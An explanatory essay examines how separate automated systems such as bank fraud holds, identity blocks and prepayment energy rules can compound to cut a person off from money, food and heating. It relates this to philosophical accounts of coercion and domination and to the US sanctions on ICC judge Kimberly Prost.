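# How separate automated systems can combine to control one person's choices

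## How can separate automated systems act on the same person at once?

An automated decision system is software that grants, refuses, prices or withdraws something for a person, with little or no human review of each case. Banks use them to stop fraud, lenders to score borrowers, online shops to reject doubtful orders, and energy suppliers to cut off meters that have run out of credit. Each system decides a narrow matter, but one person deals with dozens of them, and several can restrict that person in the same week. The worry is that these restrictions, each imposed for a good reason, might together remove so many options that the person is in effect controlled, even though no organisation intended it.

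A four-level OECD scale gives "little or no human review" a fairly exact meaning. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, uses the scale to record how much human review there was between a system's action and the harm to people. On that scale, an organisation is "in the loop" only if a person reviews each case. A suspension triggered automatically when a score passes a threshold has no human in the loop, even if a person chose the threshold.

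### A flagged payment

Karin is a fictional 58-year-old tenant who lives alone. Her example combines Sweden's phone login with Britain's payment and energy rules. On a Tuesday afternoon in January, she sends £2,400 to a carpenter she has never paid before. The bank's fraud software receives the amount, the time, the carpenter's account number and her payment history, but not the carpenter's quote. Large first payments to strangers are common in scams, so the payment's risk score passes the bank's threshold and the software holds the payment. The payment would look the same if a thief had taken over her phone, so the software also freezes her account and blocks the electronic identity the bank issued to her.

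The bank has good reason to be cautious. Britain had 232,429 reported cases in 2023 of fraudsters tricking people into sending them money, according to EMM Legal's *The New Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 Gives Banks More Time* (2024). In response, Britain introduced two measures in October 2024. One requires payment firms to reimburse victims, and the other gives the firms up to 72 hours to investigate a suspect payment. The power to investigate applies when there are reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, according to the UK government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters*. It covers only the single payment, so Karin's bank went further by freezing her whole account. The EU is planning similar rules. Under the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a provider will bear the full loss when a fraudster initiates or changes a transaction, and the receiving provider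 will have to freeze any transaction it finds suspicious. These rules are not yet law, and the final vote is due on 14 December 2026, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026).

This kind of liability makes it rational for a bank to stop many honest payments. Suppose the software estimates a 5% chance that Karin's £2,400 payment is fraudulent. If the bank would have to refund the loss, letting the payment through would cost it £120 on average, while a hold and a phone call would cost perhaps £10. The bank does better by holding the payment, even though it is 95% likely to be honest.

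Karin's phone login is modelled on Sweden's BankID, which banks issue to their own customers and which, according to BankID, thousands of companies and authorities accept. Blocking it protects her from a thief who could otherwise sign contracts in her name. Under BankID's rules, nobody can lift a block, and the holder has to get a new identity through the internet bank or at a branch. The freeze has shut Karin out of her internet bank, so she has to go to a branch. According to the same rules, the bank does not learn what a customer's login is for, so staff who block it cannot tell which other services will stop working for her.

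On Tuesday evening the grocery service charges Karin's card for Wednesday's delivery. The bank refuses the charge without giving a reason, so the grocer's software cancels the order to avoid delivering food nobody has paid for. Karin tries to add another payment method, but the grocer requires the phone login for that, and the login fails. A refused card followed by a failed identity check looks like a stolen account, so the software suspends hers.

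Karin's heating runs on a prepayment gas meter, which she tops up through an app. The app's software receives only the news that her top-up payment failed, while the meter stores her remaining credit, 40p. The supplier allows for people who cannot pay at once. Under a typical arrangement, described in British Gas' *Using Credit, Emergency Credit & Friendly Credit*, a smart meter with at least a penny of credit at 6pm will not normally cut off the gas until 9 the next morning, and the customer can then activate £10 of emergency credit. Once that is gone, the gas stays off until the next top-up, as EDF's *What happens if I run out of gas* explains. In a cold week, Karin's £10 lasts until Thursday, the day before the bank finishes its check.

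Each of these restrictions alone would be a nuisance. With a working card, Karin could walk to a shop when the delivery failed, and with a working login she could sort out the grocery account in minutes. Together the restrictions do more harm than the sum of what each would do alone, an effect called compounding, because each one removes the way round another. Citizens Advice's *Decide if prepayment is right for you* says that customers with smart prepayment meters can also top up with a card or key at a local shop or Post Office, so Karin could still restore her heating with £20 in cash. If she keeps no cash at home, or cannot walk to the shop, she has no heating. Nobody has threatened her, so it remains open whether her position could count as coercion, which in the standard sense means a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative.

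### Four ways the systems become linked

A shared flag is a warning that one organisation records about a person and others act on. For example, Karin's bank enters her in a fraud database, and a second bank rejects her application for an account. The EU's new payment rules will require payment providers to share fraud information with one another, according to *Ue*, an October 2026 report by the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. Such sharing helps catch criminals who move from bank to bank, but context gets lost. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a future welfare system in which agencies use AI agents, and the next agency typically receives only a verdict, such as "high risk". The agency that produced the verdict keeps the data and the model, including what is known about the model's errors. The next agency then treats the label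 as a fact about the person, like age or address.

Dependency means that losing one service disables others: when the bank blocks Karin's login, she can no longer manage her grocery account. Computer scientists have a way of drawing such links, the account access graph, which lists everything a person needs in order to get into an account and joins the items with "and" and "or". In an example from Büttner and Gruschka (2024), in *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings*, the graph reduces to this:

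(memory AND tablet) OR phone

The user gets in with a remembered password plus the tablet, or with the phone alone. Losing any one item is harmless, and losing the phone and the tablet together locks the user out. When Büttner and Gruschka drew such graphs for 185 Google and Apple users, they found that many would lose access to their account after losing a single device. The notation also fits Karin's heating:

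(bank account AND app) OR (bank account AND shop) OR (cash AND shop)

She appears to have three ways to pay for gas, but the freeze removes two of them at once because both depend on the bank account.

Separate organisations make correlated decisions when they refuse the same people more often than chance would produce. Two lenders that exchange no data might both refuse Karin because their models treat a recent failed payment as a sign of default. A shared flag is one cause of correlation, but similar software or data will produce it without one. Darius and colleagues conclude that agreement among such systems is poor evidence of truth, since it may only reflect a common design and training data. Safety engineers have long dealt with the same problem, which they call common-cause failure. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, concludes from operating experience that such failures contribute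 significantly to the unavailability of safety systems in power plants, because one cause can disable both the main device and its backups. A person's second bank or grocer is also a backup, and it protects her only if it does not refuse her for the same reason as the first.

In a feedback loop, one refusal can worsen the record used for the next decision. The freeze makes Karin miss a loan instalment, which lowers her credit score, and her next application fails. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar loop that doesn't require a refusal. A lender's model predicts that a borrower is likely to default, so the lender charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the borrower then defaults, the lender's data will appear to confirm the prediction. Loops can also help a person, as when repaying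 a loan raises their credit score, and Pagan and colleagues find that loops sometimes reduce bias.

Systems linked in these ways can coordinate without communicating. The grocer's software and the energy supplier's software exchange nothing, but they restrict Karin in the same week because both depend on one bank account. Darius and colleagues list a related risk, that AI agents could coordinate indirectly and fall into a harmful pattern without any direct communication. They inferred this risk from a scenario about electricity trading rather than observing it. Karin's case is simpler, and an investigator who searched the companies' records would find that the grocer and the energy supplier had no agreement and had sent each other no messages about her.

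### Five services that each make few mistakes

We can calculate how much the links between systems matter. Suppose, for illustration, that five services each wrongly refuse 2% of people in a population of 50 million.

If the errors are independent, so that a refusal by one service says nothing about the others, the probability that all five refuse the same person is

0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.02⁵ = 0.0000000032

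or 3.2 in a billion. In the whole population that comes to 0.16 people, which most likely means nobody. If all five services read the same flag, and the flag is wrong about 2% of people, then everyone whom one service wrongly refuses is refused by the other four as well. The probability is 2%, and one million people lose all five.

| Services lost | People, if errors are independent | People, if all five read one flag |
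|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2 million | 49 million |
| One | 4.6 million | 0 |
| Two | 188,000 | 0 |
| Three | 3,800 | 0 |
| Four | 39 | 0 |
| All five | 0.16 | 1 million |

Each column contains five million wrongful refusals. Every service has a 2% error rate in both, so a company that checks only its own accuracy cannot tell which column describes its customers. The shared flag concentrates the errors on one million people instead of spreading them over 4.8 million, so fewer people are wrongly refused, but each of them is refused more often.

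Real services will usually lie somewhere between these extremes, and how close they are to either has to be measured. But even a small overlap can cut many people off from every service. If only a tenth of each service's wrongful refusals come from a common flag and the rest are independent, the flag wrongly marks 0.2% of people, and about 100,000 people lose all five services.

Dependency changes the sum even where the errors stay independent. The chance of losing at least one of the five is one minus the chance of keeping them all:

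1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096

or about 9.6%. When the services stand apart, this is a mild figure, since nearly all of those people lose exactly one. Now let the other four depend on the bank. Everyone whom the bank wrongly refuses loses everything, which again makes one million people, although no flag has passed between the services and their own errors have nothing to do with each other. In the worst arrangement each service is necessary for all the rest, and the full 9.6% of people, some 4.8 million, lose all five. Adding a requirement such as "log in with your bank identity" moves a service towards that arrangement, however accurate the service is itself.

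### Freezes, closures and AI agents

How long a person stays cut off depends partly on whether the bank freezes or closes the account. An account freeze blocks the use of money that stays in the account. Karin is still a customer, and her card works again when the bank lifts the freeze, but her blocked login does not. An account closure ends the customer relationship. The bank would ordinarily pay out her balance, so she may have more money available than during a freeze, but she has to find another bank. She also cannot get a new phone login until she finds one, because BankID issues identities only to customers of participating banks. If the first bank has also shared a flag about her, other banks may reject her. Because her login depends on having a bank, the flag can then turn a few days' trouble into a lasting problem.

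The kind of software also matters. An older rule-based system applies a test that somebody wrote, such as "hold any first payment above £2,000 to a new payee". A bank can replace the test with a model that learns from past fraud and produces a score, but a fixed threshold usually still determines which scores lead to action. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and can act, for example by paying, ordering or changing settings. *Mind the Gap* (2026) proposes a similar definition but adds that the system works with minimal human intervention once somebody has set its objectives. According to the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, traditional software typically follows a fixed way of solving a problem, whereas an agent may plan several approaches and adapt them as circumstances change.

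Every step of Karin's week could run on fixed rules, and a patient engineer with the bank's, grocer's and energy supplier's manuals could have predicted it. An agent's actions would be harder to predict. If a bank gave an agent the goal of keeping fraud losses low, the agent might hold the payment, look up the carpenter's business, send Karin a question and lock her login when she was slow to answer, in an order not set out in any manual. It might equally find the carpenter's website and release the money within a minute. The ICO warns that agents may take unanticipated actions while pursuing a goal, and that working out why may require an intensive search through their logs.

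## Can there be coercion when nobody intends it?

In one week Karin has lost the use of her money, her groceries and her heating, though nobody has threatened her. Most philosophers would say that nobody has coerced her either. Kiener writes in *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that almost all theorists assume only a person or a group, not mere circumstances, can coerce. But a person can lose freedom without being coerced, and several philosophers have tried to describe what is wrong when ordinary acts by many people close off somebody's options.

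### Why coercion needs a coercer

The modern debate began with "Coercion", a 1969 essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. In the simplified version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, a person P coerces a person Q if and only if six conditions hold:

1. P aims to keep Q from doing some action A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. The claim is that if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less attractive to Q than not doing it.
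4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Part of Q's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

A robber who demands a wallet at gunpoint meets all six of Nozick's conditions, where A is keeping the wallet. Among Karin's companies, the bank comes closest, because it does want to stop her from paying the carpenter. But it doesn't announce what it will do to her if she pays. It holds the money, so she has no choice left for a threat to influence. The grocer and the energy supplier aren't trying to keep her from doing anything, since their systems only react to missing payments. Treating the three companies as one coercer doesn't meet the conditions either, because they require the coercer to have an aim, and none of the companies has an aim about Karin's situation as a whole.

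A freeze is more like force than like a threat, and some philosophers think Nozick was wrong to leave force out of his account of coercion. Scott Anderson, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, thinks of coercion as the use of a power to enforce decisions about what another person will or will not do. On that view the bank might be coercing Karin over the payment, since it has decided that the money will not go through and she cannot override that decision. Anderson's account allows more means of coercion than Nozick's, but it still requires a coercer, and nobody has decided that Karin should go without heating.

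Nozick distinguished coercion from unfreedom. The lecture handout *Coercion* (2026), which follows his essay, gives the example of a man who does not know that he will be caught if he robs a bank. He is unfree to rob it, although nobody has coerced him. Karin may likewise be unfree to heat her flat, even if nobody has coerced her.

### Threats, offers and what a person is owed

The supplier's rule, "pay or the gas stops", has the same form as the robber's "pay or I shoot". Philosophers tell the two apart by comparing each with a baseline, which is how things would otherwise go for the person. Refusing a threat leaves the person worse off than the baseline, while refusing an offer does not.

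Nozick saw that the baseline could be ambiguous. He imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one morning proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating the slave at all. Nozick resolved the ambiguity by using whichever baseline the recipient prefers. Alan Wertheimer, whose book *Coercion* (1987) is the standard work on the subject, always used the moral baseline. On his account, a proposal is coercive if refusing would leave the person worse off than they ought to be and they have no reasonable choice but to give in.

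Customers have no general right to free gas, so the supplier's rule fails Wertheimer's first condition even if Karin has no reasonable alternative. The rule also cannot influence her, because she would gladly pay but can't. The bank's freeze could become coercive, however, if the bank finishes its check and then tells her that it will release her account only if she withdraws a complaint. She is entitled to the money by then, so this is a threat, and with no heating she may have no reasonable choice but to agree.

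Critics object that a moral baseline makes it hard to describe justified coercion. Kiener gives the example of a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot." The threat is legitimate, yet many people would call it coercive. If the critics are right, showing that a bank had good reason for a freeze does not settle whether the freeze was coercive. Even on their view, though, coercion requires somebody who applies the pressure.

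### Hardship that nobody aimed at

Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian-born economist, distinguished coercion from hardship. In a reply to a critic, reprinted as *Hayek's Response to Hamowy's Critique* (1981), he gave three conditions for coercion. The coercer must be able to foresee what the other person will do, want them to do it, and leave them in a position that they regard as worse. Nobody in Karin's week meets the second condition. Hayek compared harm that isn't aimed at making someone serve another's ends to a fire or a flood, even when people caused it. Coercion, he argued, makes a person a tool of somebody else's plan, which a flood doesn't do even if it leaves its victim with terrible choices.

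Hayek accepted that small obstacles can add up. He suggested that a gang of cunning boys might drive an unpopular person out of town by placing endless minor obstacles in the person's way. On his account, then, small obstacles can together amount to coercion, provided they share a purpose.

Nozick defended the other half of this position in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined 26 men and 26 women who all rank one another in the same order of attractiveness and pair off from the top. The last man and woman can marry each other or nobody. Nozick held that their choice is still voluntary, because the other fifty people were entitled to marry as they did. If each company was likewise entitled to refuse Karin, then by his reasoning her choice among the poor options left is voluntary too. This is a serious argument against treating a combination of harmless decisions as coercion. But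 it applies only if every refusal was within the company's rights, and a freeze that lasts longer than the law allows would not be. The argument also leaves open whether anyone owes her help.

One of Hayek's examples makes this distinction harder to maintain. Settlers in an oasis depend on two springs, one dries up, and the owner of the other demands unusual services in return for water. Hayek called this coercion, although the owner did not dry up the first spring. In his reply to the critic, he explained that people have a right to count on this kind of help, so refusing it except on unusual terms makes them worse off. This explanation amounts to using a moral baseline like Wertheimer's.

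Karin could be in the same position. Suppose on Thursday a neighbour offers to top up her meter with cash if she gives up her parking space for good. David Zimmerman, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, would call this exploitation rather than coercion, because the neighbour is not the one keeping her from a better alternative. Joan McGregor would call it coercion if Karin has nobody else to turn to, the neighbour can affect whether she suffers a serious harm, and the neighbour takes advantage of that. McGregor has the better case here, because the neighbour can put the same pressure on Karin whatever caused her trouble. Refusals that nobody coordinated can therefore give a bystander the power to coerce someone.

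Some libertarians thought even Hayek's definition was too loose. Murray Rothbard, in a book chapter republished by Mises Daily, limited coercion to physical violence, or the threat of it, against a person or their property. Hayek relied on competition to keep private coercion rare, because a customer with many possible suppliers doesn't have to obey any one of them. That protection depends on the suppliers deciding independently, so it fails when they all act on the same flag, even if they compete fiercely.

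### Wider accounts of lost freedom

In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argued that a slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Pettit used the term "domination" for being subject to a power that can interfere with one's choices at will. On this view, Karin's trouble began before Tuesday, because so much of her life already depended on a bank that could cut her off.

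Pettit held that domination requires power without an effective check. Without that condition, nearly everyone would dominate nearly everyone else, since any strong passer-by could push us into the road. The police are a check on the passer-by, and Britain's 72-hour limit on investigating a suspect payment is a similar check on banks. Pettit also required the dominating party to be an agent, such as a person, a company or a state, and ruled out a mere system or network, so bad luck does not count as domination either. This keeps the idea from applying too widely, but it also means that the idea covers only part of cases like Karin's. Her bank may dominate her, but the unconnected companies that refused her that week do not do so as a group.

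The American political theorist Iris Marion Young started from the cases that Pettit's condition leaves out. Her *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. Sandy spends her savings on a car so she can live within reach of her job, then finds a flat and learns that the landlord wants three months' rent in advance. She faces homelessness, although nobody in the story has broken a rule or treated her badly. Young called this structural injustice, which arises when ordinary social processes put large groups of people at risk of domination or deprivation while giving others more opportunities.

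Sandy's timing was unlucky, and a critic could say the same about Karin's. Young replied by separating a person's history from their position. Many people with quite different histories are one setback away from homelessness, and rules that people made and could change keep them in that position. If anyone whose bank freezes their account also loses a login and a way to buy gas, what happened to Karin will happen to others, whereas a broken boiler would have been bad luck. Young argued that the people who take part in such processes share a responsibility to change them, but she did not say that anybody had coerced Sandy or that the landlord was to blame.

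The American philosopher Marilyn Frye used a birdcage to show how parts that are harmless alone can confine together. In *Oppression* (1983), she argues that someone looking closely at one wire could not see why the bird doesn't fly round it. Inspecting every wire in turn, one a day, would not explain it either. The person would have to step back to see that the wires are arranged so that each blocks the way round another. Similarly, a company that checks only its own refusals can miss how they combine with other companies' refusals to restrict a person's choices.

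Frye herself complained that people stretched the word "oppression" to cover any kind of suffering, and she gave examples of what it excludes. A rich man who breaks his leg skiing and lies in a blizzard for hours suffers, but nothing holds him there once the rescuers come. A driver who must keep to one side of the road may be frustrated, but the rule helps everyone to keep moving. To decide whether a barrier is oppressive, Frye would ask who built and maintains it, whose interests it serves, and whether it is part of a structure that immobilises a group to which the person it restricts belongs.

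Karin fits this account only partly. A fraud check resembles the traffic rule because it protects most customers, including Karin on other days. Unlike the driver, though, she cannot move at all while it applies to her. More importantly, Frye's birdcage describes the oppression of a group, such as women or a racial minority, whose members are restricted because they belong to it. One tenant's unlucky week is not oppression in that sense. The comparison would be much closer if the refusals fell mainly on, for example, recent immigrants because they had no credit history. In Karin's case, the birdcage describes how the restrictions work together but gives no grounds for saying that anybody oppresses her.

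### A crime made up of small acts

English law already has an offence for harm that appears only in a pattern of acts. Section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015*, which applies in England and Wales, makes it a crime to behave repeatedly or continuously in a controlling or coercive way towards someone personally connected to the offender. The offence requires that the behaviour has a serious effect on the victim and that the offender knows or ought to know it will. An effect is serious if the victim fears violence on at least two occasions, or suffers serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupts their usual daily activities. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

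Controlling behaviour can consist of acts that are not crimes on their own. A man might keep his wife's bank card, read her messages, take the car keys and decide when she may see her sister. A court that considered only the car keys would find little wrong. *Controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate or family relationship*, guidance from Procedures Online, describes controlling behaviour by its results, which include isolating people, exploiting their resources, depriving them of independence and regulating their daily lives. Several of these results resemble what happened to Karin.

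The section 76 offence covers some harm that the offender did not intend. An offender "ought to know" what a reasonable person with the same information would know, so a prosecutor does not have to prove that the offender meant to cause the serious effect. Procedures Online calls the behaviour "a purposeful pattern", but section 76 does not use that phrase.

Prosecutors could not use the offence against Karin's companies, because none of them is personally connected to her. Parliament could change that rule, which it has already widened once. The original wording of the *Serious Crime Act 2015* covered relatives and former partners only if they lived with the victim. The wider definition dates from 5 April 2023 (Odysseos, 2023, *Controlling and Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship*).

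Parliament would find it harder to remove the requirement for a single offender. The same person has to carry out the repeated behaviour and be in a position to know its effect. Karin's grocer knew only that a card and a login had failed, and a reasonable person with that information would not have foreseen that her flat would go cold. When several companies each act once, their acts together form a pattern, but none of the companies is an offender. This defence would be much weaker if one company ran the bank, the grocery service and the gas meter, and could see all three records.

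### Three tests

These theories disagree about words, but between them they point to three facts worth checking in any case:

1. Are the person's acceptable options gone?
2. Does getting them back depend on doing what someone wants?
3. Can anyone in particular lift the restriction?

Whether an option is acceptable should depend on the person's needs rather than their distress. Joel Feinberg measured coercion by the pressure the victim feels, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this would make a threatened pat on the back coercive for someone terrified of it. According to Kiener, Serena Olsaretti uses an objective list of needs instead. For Karin, the list would include food, heating and some means of paying for them. Counting the services she lost would not settle the matter, since a person can lose four shopping accounts and still be able to get food.

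The test about what someone wants has to allow for ordinary conditions, because nearly every restriction comes with a condition for lifting it. Karin has to visit a branch and prove who she is. If that were enough for coercion, every password would be coercive. In Nozick's distinction between threats and warnings, as the *Coercion* handout explains it, people who make threats choose the consequence partly because it makes refusal worse for the other person. A bank looking for a thief would freeze the account even if it had no interest in what Karin did next, but if it kept the account frozen until she dropped a complaint, it would be using the freeze to get something from her.

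The last test is who has the power to restore the person's options. If one organisation can do so by its own decision, the person depends on that organisation's will, though less so where a law sets a deadline and a regulator enforces it. If each organisation can reverse only its own small part of the restriction, there may be nobody who can restore all the options.

The answers give three categories:

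| Category | Acceptable options gone? | Depends on doing what someone wants? | Can anyone in particular lift it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed coercion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Domination without direction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Plain exclusion | Yes | No | No |

A person who still has acceptable options may suffer hardship but falls into none of the three categories. Pettit would say that domination begins as soon as the power exists, so the table covers only the people whom that power has already hurt. If someone demands something in return for lifting a restriction he doesn't control, his bluff counts as directed coercion as long as the victim believes him.

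If Karin has £20 in cash and can walk to the shop, her week is a hardship. Without those alternatives, it is domination without direction, because the bank wants nothing from her but could restore nearly everything by releasing the account and issuing a new login. If the bank instead closes the account and other banks turn her down, each because of its own model, she faces plain exclusion. Exclusion is not necessarily milder than directed coercion, because someone being coerced can at least give in, whereas Karin would have nobody to obey or persuade.

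The category a case falls into therefore depends partly on how the systems are linked. When systems depend on one service, whoever runs that service has power over the person. When they share a flag, whoever keeps the record has that power. When similar models refuse the same people, no one has it. A feedback loop can turn domination into exclusion, because a bank that lifts its freeze cannot undo every later decision that other companies based on a missed loan instalment.

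Directed coercion can involve companies that do not share its aim. When the United States sanctions judges of the International Criminal Court, it wants the court to change course, but a bank that closes a judge's account may only want to avoid a penalty.

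## What happens when a government list makes many systems refuse one person?

In August 2025 the United States added Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, to its sanctions list. The ICC tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Amos (2026) notes in *There Are No Bricks Here* that the same list names terrorists, drug traffickers and organised crime bosses. From 2010 to 2015 Prost was the UN official who reviewed requests to be removed from the Security Council's al-Qaida list. Even so, she told Amos that she had not really understood what sanctions do until she experienced them.

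### What Prost lost

Prost immediately lost her credit cards, although Dutch and Canadian banks had issued them. Without a card she could no longer order an Uber, book a hotel or buy tickets, so those businesses didn't have to refuse her themselves. This is the same kind of dependency as when Karin's blocked login kept her out of her grocery account.

Amazon cancelled her Canadian and Dutch accounts. The Irish Times' *‘It’s surreal’* reports that she found out when she came home, called out to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and got no answer. More recently, she was lost on a London street when Google Maps stopped working on her phone. She remembers a message saying that she was, or was dealing with, an "undesirable" person.

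She still has a debit card and limited banking in the Netherlands and Canada, but she cannot tell in advance whether a transfer will arrive. She twice sent euros to a bank in Britain, and both times a bank blocked the money on the way. One payment she has described was a wedding present. She learned from an email that a US presidential order was the reason and that she could apply for a licence to get her money back. She refuses to apply because she does not accept that the order should apply to a Canadian's money in Britain. A transfer to pay a French toll bill of about $15 also failed, and a debt collector pursued her.

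Prost called these "small annoyances" compared with the crimes she hears about in court, but she told The Irish Times that "when they all come together at once in your life, it's paralysing". Such problems compound when one removes the usual way around another. People can usually pay by bank transfer if they have no credit card, or by card if a transfer fails, but Prost has lost her credit cards and cannot rely on transfers.

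Most of these details come from Prost, who speaks publicly because she wants governments to defend the court, but other judges report similar losses. In *Prost v. Trump* (2026), a complaint filed in a New York court, Prost and two colleagues say they can no longer use credit cards, banking services or common online platforms, and that some of them cannot get health insurance. Some of her colleagues have lost their iCloud files, according to Amos, and others struggle to send money home to Africa or South America.

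The sanctions also affect the judges' families. Prost says the United States immediately cancelled visas held by colleagues' children. She also says that an American married to a listed person needs a licence to keep living with them, and could otherwise be prosecuted for buying the groceries. Prost finds this harder to bear than her own losses, because a judge who accepts a risk for herself cannot accept it on her family's behalf.

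### From a name on a list to a refused payment

President Trump signed Executive Order 14203, the order behind these refusals, on 6 February 2025. It allows the Secretary of State to list foreigners who have directly taken part in ICC efforts to investigate or prosecute an American, or a citizen of certain allies, without the consent of that citizen's country. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, then adds the name to its public list. From that moment, American people and companies must freeze any of the listed person's property they hold, and may not provide the person with money, goods or services. According to the complaint, a company that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. An individual can go to prison for up to 20 years.

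Companies apply the list with name-screening software, which compares customers and payments with every name on it. The software also has to catch spelling variants. A simple method counts how many letters a person would have to add, remove or change to turn one name into the other. "Kimberley Prost" differs from "Kimberly Prost" by one letter out of 15 characters, so the similarity is

1 − 1/15 ≈ 0.93

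If the company's threshold is 0.85, the software raises an alert. An employee may then compare dates of birth to rule out a namesake, although banks and platforms seldom disclose how often this happens. For Prost the match is correct, and every service can identify her perfectly and still refuse her. In the earlier example of five services, the harm came from a shared flag that was wrong about 2% of people.

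A payment can pass through this software several times. If a Dutch bank has no account with the receiving British bank, it pays through a correspondent bank that has a relationship with both. The payment includes the sender's name, so each bank along the way can screen it. If one of them is American, it has to block the money, which means holding it rather than sending it back. Prost believes this happened to her euros, and that the correspondent was the British branch of Bank of America. She also cannot buy US dollars, or some other currencies, because the transaction would go through the American financial system.

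The order does not bind a European bank that acts outside the United States. Many European banks refuse listed people anyway to avoid the risk of a penalty. Refusing more people or transactions than the law requires for this reason is called over-compliance. The order also lets the Secretary of State list any foreigner who provides goods or services to a listed person, so a bank that keeps a judge as a customer could in principle be listed itself.

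Even a tiny risk of this kind can outweigh the value of one customer. Suppose a bank earns €200 a year from a judge's account and would lose €1 billion if it lost its American business. If keeping the account creates a one-in-a-million chance of that each year, the average cost is €1,000 a year, five times what the account brings in. The bank then has a financial reason to close the account, whatever it thinks of the ICC.

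It is easy to call every refusal outside the United States over-compliance, but Prost's losses have different causes:

| What Prost lost | Who refused | Did the US order bind them? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | Dutch and Canadian banks | Not directly, but the largest card networks are American |
| Amazon accounts and Alexa | Amazon | Yes |
| Google Maps | Google | Yes |
| Euro transfers to Britain | A bank on the way | Yes, if it was Bank of America |
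| Toll payment in France | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ride and hotel bookings | Nobody had to | She had no card to book with |

Prost calls the blocking of her euros over-compliance, but if she is right about Bank of America, US law probably required the block, because American sanctions rules treat the foreign branches of American banks as American. In that case, asking European banks to take more risk would not have freed the money, but a route without an American bank might have, if the other banks were willing to handle the payment.

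Britain was one of nine countries that publicly condemned the sanctions in October 2026. Yet Prost says in Novara Media's *ICC Judge Loses Access to Funds in UK Due to US Sanctions* (2026) that when she asked the British authorities for help, they treated the block as a decision by private industry. A bank can answer that it is following an American order, so each can deny responsibility. Prost wants the European Union to use a law that could protect people in her position.

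### The American case against the court

Neither the United States nor Israel is a member of the ICC, so the executive order describes the court's investigations of their citizens as illegitimate. It objects in particular to the arrest warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, and Yoav Gallant, his former defence minister. Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, has called the court politicised and said its claim to prosecute Americans threatens national sovereignty and security.

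The court's supporters reply that its founding treaty covers crimes committed on a member's territory, whatever the suspect's nationality. Afghanistan and Palestine are members. The judges add in their complaint that the United States supported the court when it applied the same rule to Russians accused of crimes in Ukraine. President Biden called the warrant for Vladimir Putin justified, although Russia is not a member either.

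The United States listed Prost for a single ruling. In March 2020 she was on the appeals panel that unanimously allowed the prosecutor to investigate alleged crimes in Afghanistan by the Taliban, Afghan forces and Americans. She had spent less than five months on the case, and was no longer working on it when Rubio listed her more than five years later. By then the prosecutor had long since turned to the Taliban and Islamic State, and nobody had announced a request for a warrant against an American.

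The campaign has since grown. Just Security reports that the listings of 18 August 2026 reached the court's presidency, after eight earlier listings of judges, and that the American government moved from disputing particular cases to condemning the whole court. Rubio had already promised in July to dismantle the court "brick by brick", according to Dominican Republic Post's *ICC judge Kimberly Prost tries war crimes* (2026). By December 2026 the list included the nine of the court's 18 judges who had worked on Afghanistan or on Israel and Palestine.

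On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the court itself. The stated aim is to cripple the court's operations, according to AFP's *US announces sanctions on ICC, hours after Nobel award to former judge* (2026). As Prost explains it, the listing applies to the court only as far as it supports the two disputed investigations. The Treasury has also issued licences that let the court keep functioning. Some American companies, which the order does bind, have nevertheless over-complied by cutting off anyone they know to work there. Because the Treasury can withdraw its licences at any time, the court depends on American permission even while it has it, which is the kind of dependence Pettit meant by domination.

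In November 2026 the New York court dismissed most of the judges' claims, including the challenge to the executive order itself. The surviving claim, which Prost considers the strongest, is that the government cannot properly apply the order to judges, who do not choose their cases. Two American campaign groups won a separate ruling on 23 November. According to Hurowitz (2026), in *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory*, it stops the government from punishing Americans who share evidence of Israeli war crimes with the ICC. This makes it safer to help the ICC but does not remove any judges from the list.

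### Did the judges give way?

The judges write in their complaint that they have resisted the pressure. Prost's lawyers at the Justice Initiative say in *Kimberly Prost et al. v. Donald J. Trump et al* that all three judges continue to decide cases impartially. Inskeep and Al-Waheidi (2026) report in *What life under U.S. sanctions looks like for one ICC judge* that Prost was still hearing cases in October 2026.

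The people making these statements have a strong reason to make them, because a judge who admitted to changing a vote out of fear would be admitting to breaking an oath. ICC judges also deliberate in secret, so the court's public decisions are better evidence. In June 2026, 16 months after the executive order, the warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant were still in force. The appeals judges had told a lower chamber to reconsider Israel's objection to the court's jurisdiction, but they had not set the warrants aside. That makes it unlikely that the court has given in, although it doesn't rule out that some judge has become more cautious.

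Comparing the votes of the nine listed judges with those of the other nine would not show whether the sanctions affected how judges vote. The United States chose the nine because of the cases they had worked on, so the two groups differed before the sanctions began. The sanctions could also influence the unlisted judges, who now know that certain rulings might get them sanctioned too.

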